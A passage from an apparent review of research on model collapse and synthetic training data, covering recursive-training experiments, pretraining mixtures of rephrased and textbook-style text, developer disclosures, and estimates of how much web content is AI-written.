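A group can also keep its share while its most characteristic members disappear. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) studied this in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, using small images from Fashion-MNIST, 80 percent showing T-shirts and 20 percent showing bags. Each generation trained on 72 fresh real images and 56 images from the previous model.

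The researchers used a fixed classifier to identify images of bags. They counted a bag as typical if it scored at least as high as the median real bag. About 10 percent of all real images scored that high. They also added random noise to the compressed codes behind the synthetic images to simulate corruption between generations.

After six rounds the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their reference share. In an average round, the noise pushed enough T-shirts across the classifier's boundary to raise the share of bags among the synthetic images by 2.3 percentage points, and it cut the share of typical bags from 6.5 to 2.8 percent by pushing them towards the edge of their category.

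Without the added noise, typical bags kept only 82 percent of their reference share, even though more than half of every training set was fresh real data. The noise also made severe failures more common. Typical bags fell below half their reference share in 35 percent of runs with noise, compared with 9 percent without it.

Rarer bags did worse even without noise. The risk of such a failure exceeded 20 percent in 15 of the 16 settings where bags made up between 1.25 and 12.5 percent of the real data. As with the word list, the reason may be that small samples can miss rare items. At 1.25 percent, a set of 128 real images contains 1.6 bags on average, and about one set in five contains none.

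Zhang and colleagues also found that the total amount of noise is a poor guide to the risk. In a two-dimensional test with a rare group of 5 percent, they added noise either to every synthetic point or, at twice the size, to a quarter of the points, which gives the same overall variance. The core of the rare group fell below half its reference share in 26 percent of runs with noise on every point and 52 percent of runs with noise on a quarter of the points.

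The image results come from one pair of categories and training sets of only 128 pictures, so the percentages will not carry over to large models, though the mismatch between a category's label and its contents could well do so. For example, a corpus could keep its share of documents in a dialect while those documents lost the vocabulary and grammar that distinguish the dialect.

### Evidence from language models

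Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether repeated training strengthens gender stereotypes. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 27,752 short biographies covering 28 professions equally. In each of five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies that replaced the old ones.

The model either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography ("seeded") or wrote a new one after seeing three real examples ("few-shot"). Training either continued from the previous round's model or restarted from the same earlier model each time. The table shows how much the model's success at recognising professions differs between men's and women's biographies, with higher scores being worse.

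| Round | Seeded, continued | Few-shot, continued | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in every version during the first round. In the seeded, continued version, existing associations strengthened, with nurses linked more closely to women and professors to men, while vocabulary variety changed comparatively little. The later results are less clear. The score changed by as much as four points from one round to the next, and in the few-shot, continued version it ended almost where it began. By then that model was scoring no better than chance on a general knowledge test, so the gap may have narrowed because the model had become worse for everyone.

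Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness declines before the usual signs of collapse appear. They cite perplexity, which improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded, continued version. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training data, so the drop shows that the biographies had become more predictable and does not measure how well the model handled human text. Meanwhile, accuracy on the general knowledge test fell from 42 to 32 percent. The first round supports their claim better, because the gap grew by 2.7 points while general knowledge hardly changed.

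The experiment covers gender in English biographies and does not measure dialects or languages with little text. For those, the word list and the dialect example provide predictions that still need testing on language models.

The evidence on rare facts is indirect. The earlier test of truncated cross-entropy measured recall of repeatedly rewritten facts, but did not separate rare facts from common ones. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites work on "knowledge collapse", in which a model's text stays grammatical and confident long after its factual accuracy starts to fall. If rare facts are lost first, readers may not notice, because few people can check them.

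### Separating recursion from other causes

Rare content can disappear for reasons that have little to do with repeated training, and each cause leaves a different pattern. Sampling at a low temperature narrows even the first synthetic dataset, and so does preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly.

| Cause | What disappears | How the loss develops |
|---|---|---|
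| Sampling error | Rare items, at random | Builds up over the rounds, and larger datasets slow it |
| Low temperature or a cut-off | Whatever the model finds improbable | Starts in the first synthetic dataset and repeats, whatever its size |
| Preference training | Whatever people rate lower | Starts in the first synthetic dataset, and repeats if each new model goes through it |

Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found in *Data Feedback Loops* that how much bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Suppose 70 percent of the nurses in a set of biographies are women. A model that samples faithfully keeps the share at 70 percent on average, while one that always picks the more likely gender raises it to 100 percent in one round. At a temperature of 0.5, if a single word decides the gender, the share rises to 84 percent in the first round, 97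 percent in the second and 99.9 percent in the third.

Repetition matters in the last case only because each round adds an error in the same direction, and the errors compound. With a temperature of 1 and a very large dataset, the same loop would hardly change the share.

Proskurina and colleagues trained on biographies generated at a temperature of 0.9. In the same simple calculation, that temperature would raise a 70 percent majority to about 72 percent in the first round and 81 percent by the fifth. Temperature could explain a slow rise in bias, but it fits poorly with the seeded, restarted version, where nearly all the increase came in the first round. Something about learning from the model's own biographies seems to matter even without much repetition. Preference training probably doesn't explain the increase, because the study used the base model.

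They also compared generated biographies with human ones at different temperatures. The seeded biographies had a much less varied vocabulary than the human ones at low temperatures, came close at 0.9, and were more varied at 1.2. These differences appeared without any recursion, and they do not show how temperature affects bias over several rounds, because the training experiments used only one temperature.

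The CelebA results also reflect causes other than recursion. The first generator already misrepresented the balance of the dataset, and the classifiers trained on its images performed close to chance from the start. A chain of models can only pass on and enlarge such an error. To isolate the effect of recursion, researchers would need to compare each round with the first synthetic dataset as well as with the real data, and repeat the loop at a temperature of 1.

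Preference training can also narrow a model's output within a few rounds, as in the earlier example of the unusual style. Text that a preference-trained chatbot posts online is narrow from the start, even if its developers never trained it on synthetic data.

### Group quotas and their costs

Developers can try to protect small groups by giving them quotas. Wyllie and colleagues tested a method called STAR, which balances each training batch as far as possible across combinations of group and class. For a batch of b examples, it draws 1.25b candidates (1.33b for the house-number data), labels them, fills the quotas where it can and fills any remaining places at random.

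Quotas for the generators preserved the balance of groups and classes better than quotas for the classifiers on all four datasets. They also gave fairer results on coloured MNIST and CelebA but lowered accuracy somewhat, and they still could not make the groups equal on CelebA. They failed on FairFace for the smallest combinations of race, age and gender because the generators produced too few examples to choose from.

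Part of this limit comes from the candidate budget. With four categories, each quota is a quarter of the batch. A category that supplies 1 percent of the candidates can fill at most 1.25 percent of the batch. Filling its quota would take 25 candidates for every place in the batch.

Small gains can compound if each new model reproduces the share it learned. A group that grows by 25 percent per round would go from 1 percent to about 9 percent in ten rounds. But if the models write a dialect at only half the learned rate, its share shrinks by more than a third each round despite the 25 percent gain. It would take two candidates per place just to hold the share steady, and no number of synthetic candidates will help if the models never write the dialect.

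Quotas can also add to the damage they are meant to prevent. Wyllie and colleagues warn that because the method selects examples from a small group more often, those examples may pass through more generations of models, pick up more labelling errors and degrade faster. The method also needs group labels, which web text rarely has, and a classifier used to add them may be least accurate for the groups that most need protection. As with the bags, a corpus can meet a quota with examples that have lost what made the group distinctive.

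Repeating real examples avoids the extra generations. In the dialect example, including the original dialect documents ten times each would bring the dialect back to about 1 percent of the pool and enlarge the pool by less than 1 percent. This takes little compute, but it requires identifying the dialect, and a model may memorise documents it sees so often. Repetition also adds nothing that the first collection missed, so covering the dialect's rarer words would still require new text from the people who use it.

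Removing suspected synthetic text can also remove unusual human writing. The screening method from Myakala and colleagues checks text for a narrow vocabulary, missing rare word sequences and unusually close agreement between three small language models. Human-written legal, clinical and programming texts can be repetitive too. With a naive threshold, the method wrongly flagged clean text about four times as often as intended. Better statistical methods for estimating the threshold brought the rate close to the target, but calibrating the method for a domain still requires a reliable sample of older human text from that domain.

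## What pretraining experiments with synthetic text show

Many experiments suggest that deliberately adding synthetic text to pretraining data can improve the next model. But nearly all of them cover a single generation, so they provide little evidence about what happens when each model trains on text generated by the previous one.

### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

Most synthetic text in pretraining experiments is either rephrased or textbook-style. A model makes rephrased text by rewriting a human-written web page in a cleaner style or a different format, such as questions and answers. It makes textbook-style text by writing new material from a prompt that supplies little more than a topic or an outline, so the content comes mostly from what the model learned in training rather than from a human-written source page.

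Samples in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) show that both kinds can introduce errors. One web page advertised a car part that bolts into the standard location. In the question-and-answer version, the verb "bolts" became a noun, in a question about where the bolts would go. A textbook outline about a baseball team's spring training listed a league as one of the team's two training fields. The generator wrote the chapters from the outline alone, so it could not use the original page to correct such a mistake.

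### A thousand models trained on mixtures

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, each on up to 200 billion tokens. Their real data was unfiltered text from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote three kinds of synthetic text: pages rephrased in the style of Wikipedia, pages rephrased as questions and answers, and textbooks for four audiences. The main experiments compared training sets that were entirely real, one-third synthetic, two-thirds synthetic and entirely synthetic.

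They measured test loss on 14 kinds of English text, including books, patents, research papers and film subtitles, and on WikiText-103. For models with 1 billion parameters, they described the loss by the formula

L(D) = B/D^β + E,

where D is the number of training tokens, B and β describe how the loss falls, and E is the level it approaches with unlimited data. A fit to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41 percent. They then extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens, and used similar curves to project results for larger models.

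| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No clear gain, and projected to be worse for larger models |
| One-third rephrased | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets |
| Two-thirds rephrased | Similar to one-third, but slightly worse than one-third for larger models |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Worse |
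| One-third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens, though the advantage seems to shrink as models grow |

With a fivefold speed-up, a model trained on the mixture of web and synthetic text needs 20 billion tokens to reach the loss that a model trained on web text alone reaches after 100 billion. This comparison excludes the compute needed to generate the synthetic text.

To find the best synthetic share, Kang and colleagues trained about 400 of the models on a finer range of mixtures. For Wikipedia-style text, the best share was about 30 percent at every scale they tested. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50 percent towards 30 percent as models and budgets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5 percent at small scales and rose at larger ones. They list no shares between 20 and 50 percent for this search, so the 30 percent figure is approximate.

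Larger generators did not always produce better training text. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3 billion (3B), 8B and 70B parameters rephrase the same pages, then trained 1B-parameter models on the results. Text from the 8B model was better for training than text from the 3B model. Text from the 70B model was no better than the 8B model's in question-and-answer format, and consistently worse in Wikipedia style.

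### Evidence for and against collapse

Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse mixed. Rephrased text caused no degradation at the scales they consider foreseeable, which counts against the idea that synthetic data always makes a model worse. But they say synthetic textbooks showed the patterns predicted by model collapse, because loss was notably higher, especially at small data budgets.

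The textbook results fit the theory less well than this suggests. If a constant synthetic share keeps the error from falling below a certain level, the harm should be hard to see with little data and become clearer as data is added. Instead, the mixture with one-third textbooks did worse than web text at first and overtook it after about 20 billion tokens. A simpler explanation is that the textbooks covered too narrow a range of writing to substitute well for web pages when the model had seen few web pages.

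The estimates of E also appear to contradict the theoretical floor, but they are weak evidence about unlimited data. Kang and colleagues project that nearly every training set containing synthetic text would eventually reach a lower loss than web text alone. They project this even for pure textbooks, which did clearly worse in the actual runs.

The comparison also departs from the theory's assumption that the real training data and the test data come from the same distribution. The real data was unfiltered web pages, while much of the test data came from edited sources such as books and research papers. Rewriting a messy page in the style of an encyclopedia could help with such a test even if it loses information about the web. Cleaner writing might explain the gain, but similar vocabulary does not, because Common Crawl's word frequencies were the closest to those of the test sets.

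The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl. Loss was high on words that were frequent in the tests but rare or absent in training, including some Danish and Turkish words. No single training set covered all of these words. Average loss can therefore be lower even when some of the distribution's tail is missing.

### Which rewriting works best

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used stronger real data for comparison. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on FineWeb-HQ, web pages rated highly for educational value, gave a score of 11.8, and training on DCLM, another filtered web dataset, gave 13.8. Replacing half of the FineWeb-HQ text with Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the score to 13.1, still below that of DCLM.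 Better filtering of real pages may therefore achieve part of the gain that Kang and colleagues found from rephrasing.

Four other formats did better than DCLM when mixed with real text, but only mathematics problems did so on their own.

| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half real |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
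| Lists of frequent questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10 to 90 percent, scores peaked between 60 and 80 percent, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues found best. The studies used different real data and formats, and they also used different measures: benchmark scores for Niklaus and colleagues, and test loss for Kang and colleagues. Training on text that resembles a benchmark's questions can raise its score, while a low test loss requires predicting all kinds of writing. For example, training on tables raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing data quality with a match to benchmark formats.

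They also found little reason to use a large generator. With the mathematics format, text from a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters led to a score of 15.3, and text from one with 27 billion led to 14.8. Scores varied by about 0.2 to 0.5 points between repeated runs, so the smaller model's lead means little.

Variety in the synthetic text mattered more than how closely it followed the prompt. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics problems, every text by Alibaba's Qwen3 had the requested problem and solution, while only 68 percent of those by SmolLM2, another small model, had complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to what they call template collapse, in which a generator keeps repeating the same form. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen3 texts opened with the same word. This loss of variety is already present in the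 first synthetic dataset, so it does not depend on repeated training.

Rephrasing can also make poor pages useful. A model trained half on FineWeb-HQ and half on rewritten low-quality pages scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for FineWeb-HQ alone. When the original pages are good, there may be nothing to gain. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion more tokens of high-quality web text, question-and-answer rewrites of the same documents, or both. The average benchmark scores were 44.0, 44.1 and 43.9 percent, respectively. The developers chose the web text, which was slightly better for knowledge and mathematics.

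Textbooks can work better than they did for Kang and colleagues. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) grouped related documents, planned a table of contents and had a model write whole books from them. Training on these books raised average scores by 1.2 points compared with training on separate rewrites of documents from the same pool. Splitting the books into independent sections lowered the average score by 1.0 point, although the text was the same. In a test with Llama 3 8B, the synthetic books outperformed natural ones. Because these books draw on retrieved documents, they combine features of rephrased and textbook-style text.

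### Learning without a stronger teacher

When a generator was trained on more data than the new model, it is hard to tell whether its synthetic text helps in itself or simply transfers knowledge from a better model. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the generator's data advantage by training it on the same real documents as the final model.

They first found pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and code that implements its method. They then trained a model to write the second document of each pair given the first. They used this model to write new documents based on the original collection, and trained a new 3-billion-parameter model on both the real and the synthetic text.

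Yang and colleagues compared this with repeating the real documents, which a developer might otherwise do when text is scarce. Repetition is a poor substitute for new text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a 400-million-parameter model averaged 48 percent on benchmarks when trained on 13.1 billion unique tokens, but only 44 percent when trained repeatedly on 0.4 billion.

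The table shows Yang and colleagues' average accuracy on question-answering tests, in percent.

| Training text | Budget of 200 billion tokens | Budget of 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Real text, repeated 20 times | 47.7 | 55.4 |
| Repeated real text plus synthetic text | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| Much more unique real text | 53.2 | 57.1 |

The synthetic text provided a little under half of the gain available from more real text. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that a model learns nothing on average from exact samples of its own distribution, because the generator had also learned how documents relate to each other. Ordinary pretraining on separate documents does not teach this directly.

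However, an automated check found factual errors in 15.1 percent of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7 percent in the larger one, compared with 1.8 percent of real documents. The final models still improved, but Yang and colleagues did not use them to write another dataset, so the experiments do not show whether such errors build up.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the best synthetic share in this kind of training rises with model size, from about 12.5 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to about 25 percent for a 6-billion-parameter one. The optimum for the larger model could be higher still, because 25 percent was the highest share tested. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models tolerate less synthetic text. One possible reason for the difference is that using less synthetic text in the 2026 study meant repeating the same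 real documents more often, and larger models may memorise repeated documents sooner. Kang and colleagues had enough web text to avoid repetition.

### Repeated training across the Pythia models

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, tested more than one round, but they fine-tuned existing models instead of pretraining new ones. They used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models wrote examples for five kinds of task, and these unfiltered examples made up 0 to 50 percent of the next training set. Most of the roughly 300 runs used the 6.9-billion-parameter model and a single round.

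| Synthetic share, one round | Mathematics | Common sense | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.1 | 58.3 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 22.8 | 57.1 | 67.3 |
| 30% | 19.3 | 54.2 | 65.1 |
| 50% | 14.2 | 49.1 | 60.3 |

Du and colleagues conclude that up to 20 percent synthetic data is safe and that harm accelerates above 30 percent. They also found that larger models were more robust. With 30 percent synthetic data, the smallest model lost 38 percent of its mathematics score and the largest lost 16 percent. But the synthetic examples replaced real ones, so some of the decline may be due to having less real data.

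Inconsistencies in the paper make these thresholds unreliable. It gives two mathematics scores, 19.3 and 23.8, for the same model after one round with 30 percent synthetic data. The higher score supports Du and colleagues' claim that a model becomes overconfident before it becomes less accurate, which would give developers an early warning. If the lower score is correct, accuracy fell in the first round too. Their formula for the safe share also gives about 16 percent for the 12-billion-parameter model, while the text gives 27 percent.

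Over three rounds with 30 percent synthetic data, the mathematics score fell from 24.1 (if the higher first-round figure is right) to 18.9. This suggests that unfiltered synthetic text can do cumulative harm even when most of the data is real. It is weak evidence about pretraining, where synthetic text is a small part of a much broader corpus or has been filtered.

### What developers disclose

Synthetic text is now standard in pretraining. Niklaus and colleagues note that Su and colleagues (2025) rephrased two trillion tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, lists xAI and the developers of Kimi and Qwen among the organisations building ever larger rephrased corpora.

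Some developers of open models publish figures on synthetic data, but usually not the synthetic share of all of a model's training data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers a 550-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an additional training stage for a later model. The table also includes Motif 3, whose corpus is described earlier.

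| Model | Training text | What the developer states |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion tokens | DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, but the report does not give the share used |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion tokens | Filtered and synthetic web text together make up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion tokens | About 70% comes from NVIDIA's published datasets, which include both real and synthetic text |
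| Nemotron 3.5 Super, additional stage | 100 billion tokens | 10% is text in Indian languages, with synthetic and natural text combined |

Most of Trinity Large's synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion tokens, is rephrased web pages. Another trillion tokens are multilingual, and about 800 billion are code. DatologyAI, which contributed to the report, sells data curation and so has an interest in the method succeeding. Still, the scale shows that developers will risk an expensive training run on such text.

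NVIDIA also tested smaller synthetic datasets. Extra training that included a new legal collection, much of it synthetic, raised a smaller model's average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. Another dataset, made up of synthetic questions, raised a score on difficult science questions from 30.8 to 41.9. The generator wrote these questions using the training portions of public benchmarks as examples, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format.

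Synthetic text already passes from one developer to another. NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3 to write parts of its legal collection, and Motif 3's developers included that collection in their own training corpus. Unlike text scraped from the web, this text has a documented origin, so a later developer can trace it and leave it out.

A model translated selected English documents into 12 Indian languages, with automatic quality checks and human review of a sample. Translation can provide more training text in languages that have little text online. But it cannot add local facts missing from the English documents or expressions that the translating model never uses.

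### One good generation is not a safe loop

These experiments show that synthetic text can improve a model when people choose the source pages, test different prompts and keep plenty of real data. They do not test what happens when every new generator is trained on a web full of earlier generators' output.

Rephrasing is safer partly because each rewrite starts from a page written by a person. As the web fills with generated pages, more of the sources will be synthetic, and a rephrased page may be a rewrite of a rewrite. When Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues had models rewrite the same texts at several successive stages, recall of the facts in them deteriorated, a loss that experiments with one round of rephrasing cannot reveal.

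The usual measures would also miss some of the damage. Kang and colleagues relied mainly on average loss and Niklaus and colleagues on English benchmarks, and neither group tested whether the trained models still wrote in uncommon dialects or remembered rare facts. Some loss of detail is likely, since rewrites can be much shorter than their sources. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the web documents in the source dataset, though a length limit of 1,024 tokens accounts for part of the difference.

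### The argument from continued progress

Frontier models have kept improving while generated text has spread across the web and developers have deliberately added trillions of synthetic tokens to training data. This is good evidence against the prediction that ordinary exposure to synthetic data would quickly ruin new models. It also suggests that developers can manage the problem well enough for now.

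Synthetic data could be harming models even if each new model is better than the last, because other improvements could hide the harm. Suppose that better methods and more computing halve a model's error in each generation, while synthetic data raises it by 20 percent. Each new model would then have 60 percent of its predecessor's error. After five generations, the error would have fallen by 92 percent, but it would still be about 2.5 times as high as it would have been without the synthetic data.

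Progress also does not show which of the four positions is right. The largest developers disclose little about their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is synthetic, how strictly they filter it or how much old human text they reuse. A model might improve because accumulation works, because selection works, or because its developers kept most generated web text out. Nemotron 3 Ultra scores higher than several other large open models, but NVIDIA did not train a version without synthetic text for comparison.

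Public benchmarks also tend to measure skills that developers try hard to improve, such as mathematics and programming, where they can check synthetic answers. A model could improve quickly in these areas while its knowledge of obscure subjects or small languages stagnated. To test for this, a developer would have to train two large models with the same computing budget, one with synthetic text and one without, and compare them on rare content, though the comparison would cover only one generation.

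## How much AI text future web corpora will contain, and what can be done about it

According to measurements published in 2026, between a tenth and a quarter of the pages in recent web crawls contain AI text, as do about a third of newly published English pages. These figures include pages that people wrote and a model edited, as well as pages that a model wrote by itself, so "AI text" is a broader category here than synthetic data.

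### A tenth of all pages, a third of recent ones

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the pages through Open Pangram, a free detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted those scoring at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI authorship. In the July 2026 sample, 10 percent of the pages met that threshold. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, 35 percent did.

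The figures differ because a crawl collects old pages along with new ones, and people wrote nearly all the old ones. If the dated pages are typical of the crawl and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written pages as AI text, about a quarter of the pages in the July crawl date from after ChatGPT's release.

However, Pew Research Center notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a publication date in their code, and that these are not a random subset. The July sample therefore contains at most about 1,500 dated pages. News articles and blog posts probably have dates more often than shop listings do, so the true figure for all recent pages could be higher or lower than 35 percent.

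The researchers also ran 62,370 of the pages through a commercial detector from the same company, Pangram. The two detectors agreed on 96 percent of pages, but random flagging at the same rates would produce agreement on about 90 percent. If both flagged equally many pages, each did not flag more than a third of the pages that the other flagged. The overall shares they flagged were still close, so the detectors are better at estimating the share of AI text in a crawl than at judging a single page.

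Changes in punctuation, which can be measured without an AI detector, also suggest that AI text is increasing. In pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the frequency of em dashes, which chatbots use heavily, rose from about 6 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11 in 2026.

### A larger sample and a higher estimate

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 24 percent of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained AI text.

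Unlike the Pew researchers, they corrected for detector errors. Suppose a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share q of human pages. If it flags a share f of all pages, the true AI share is

p = (f − q)/(s − q).

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, with error rates that vary by language and type of site. They estimated q from pages crawled before 2022, which few models could have written, and s from labelled collections of AI text. They combined Open Pangram with a second detector, Binoculars, but their model implies that Binoculars is barely better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram.

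Their estimate for English-only pages is 33 percent, more than three times Pew's 10 percent, although both groups applied the same detector to the same archive. On one benchmark, Open Pangram caught 72 percent of AI-generated English text. With a detection rate of s = 0.72 and a false positive rate of q = 0.01, the Pew figure rises to about 13 percent.

Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which excluded 42 percent of the archive. If the same share of the Pew pages were that short and the detector flagged none of them, excluding them would raise the Pew figure again, to about 22 percent. The remaining gap could come from the cut-off score, from the menus and other clutter that the Pew researchers left in the text, or from assumptions in the larger study's model.

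The studies agree more on where AI text is common. The table shows the raw Pew rates for English pages in 2026 and the corrected estimates of Visokay and colleagues for all languages in August 2026.

| Domain type | Raw rate, English pages | Corrected estimate, all languages |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The raw .gov rate is based on only about five flagged pages. Visokay and colleagues also found that AI text is least common, at 12 percent of pages, on the sites that other well-linked sites link to most. It is most common, at 28 percent, on the least-linked sites, which include small businesses, local clubs and personal pages. A developer who favours well-linked sources would therefore collect less AI text than the crawl average suggests.

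### New pages and the trend

For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, using the oldest saved copy of each page. They ran each page's longest paragraph through a commercial Pangram detector if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35 percent of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from zero before ChatGPT.

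This matches the Pew figure for dated pages, but the Pew figure is an average over all pages dated since late 2022, including those from 2023, when AI text was still uncommon. If the AI share of new pages rose steadily from zero to 35 percent by May 2025, and half of the recent pages in the Pew sample appeared after that, the earlier half would average about 18 percent. The later half would then have to average about 52 percent to produce the Pew figure.

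Other evidence suggests that growth in the AI share of new articles has slowed. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Their own estimate of the AI share of the whole crawl rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Both findings can be true, because the share in the whole crawl keeps rising towards the share among new pages even when the share among new pages is stable.

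If AI text's share of all crawled pages grows by 8.1 percentage points a year, it would reach half in late 2029. If the share among new pages levels off below half, the share of the whole crawl would never reach half. All three studies rely on Pangram's detectors, so any error those detectors share affects all three studies.

### Which training regime the web resembles

The web most resembles a data pool that keeps receiving fresh real data. Old pages persist, both online and in Common Crawl's archive, which goes back to 2008, and people keep publishing new ones. But developers filter each crawl and train on only part of it, so their training data is also subsampled. They also add synthetic text deliberately. AI text's share of a training set can therefore be well above or below its share of the crawl.

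Human editing also makes the comparison harder. Visokay and colleagues describe a benchmark of 258 essays and scientific texts that people wrote with language models. In the median text, the model produced 77 percent of the tokens. A detector would correctly flag such a text, but its author may have supplied the facts, rejected bad drafts and corrected errors. In the theory of model collapse, that author would count partly as a source of real data and partly as a verifier, unlike someone who publishes thousands of generated pages without reading them.

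The AI pages seem less varied. Dolezal and colleagues converted pages into numerical representations of their meaning and found that AI pages were 33 percent more similar to one another than human pages were. They found no statistically significant fall in factual accuracy as AI text spread, but they could easily have missed one because fifty people checked claims from only five articles each, fewer than eight articles for each month of the study.

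### Is more than half of new text synthetic?

In theory, when the data pool keeps growing and less than half of each new batch is synthetic, error falls at the same rate as with purely real data. The measured share, 35 percent, is below this threshold. Removing all the synthetic data at that share would still eventually cut the squared error by slightly more than half in the simple example of estimating an average.

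The comparison is only suggestive, partly because the measured share is uncertain. If the detector behind the Pew figure catches only 72 percent of AI pages, the true share of dated pages is about 48 percent, almost exactly the threshold. The studies also count pages, whereas models train on tokens, and AI pages may differ in length from human ones.

The theory also makes assumptions that the web does not meet. It assumes that synthetic examples come straight from the previous model, with no human editing, and that generators make no systematic errors. Such errors would persist both above and below the threshold. An average for the whole web also hides large differences between sources. The AI share of new text could already exceed one half on minor commercial sites while staying far below that on university pages.

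### Removing or down-weighting suspect pages

Detection accuracy varies by language. The table applies the error rates that Visokay and colleagues report for Open Pangram to their August 2026 estimates, assuming that a developer deletes every flagged page.

| Language of page | AI share before | AI share after | Human pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 33% | 13% | 4.5% |
| English and another language | 20% | 9% | 28.5% |
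| No English | 17% | 12% | about 1% or less |

This filter is useful for English pages, but it would delete more human than AI pages if applied to bilingual ones, and it would miss nearly two-thirds of the AI text outside English.

The newest commercial Pangram detector did much better, flagging only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and catching 71 percent of the AI texts in a non-English benchmark, compared with 36 percent for the open version. But Pangram charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues could afford it only for checks on small samples, and screening trillions of tokens with it would be expensive.

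Screening whole batches of text can also be slow. A basic version of the method from Myakala and colleagues, run without graphics processors, needs about 3,700 to 7,000 processor-hours per billion tokens. Using the compute-intensive step only on borderline batches cuts this by about 62 percent.

Their experiment also gives no evidence that screening improves the resulting model. They mixed eight invented facts into a small collection that was 70 percent synthetic and fine-tuned a model on it. The model recalled seven or eight of the facts before any screening, so there was little or nothing for screening to improve. When they deleted the most suspicious three-quarters of the collection, recall fell to five or six facts, because the deleted text included some of the documents that stated them.

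Giving flagged pages less weight, rather than deleting them, lets human pages flagged by mistake keep some influence. Suppose 35 percent of new English pages contain AI text and the detector has the error rates in the table. Deleting flagged pages lowers the AI share to about 14 percent, while counting each at a tenth of its normal weight lowers it to about 16 percent. In the regression model with a constant gap between real and synthetic labels, deletion would lower the error floor by about 85 percent and down-weighting by about 78 percent.

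### Watermarks and provenance records

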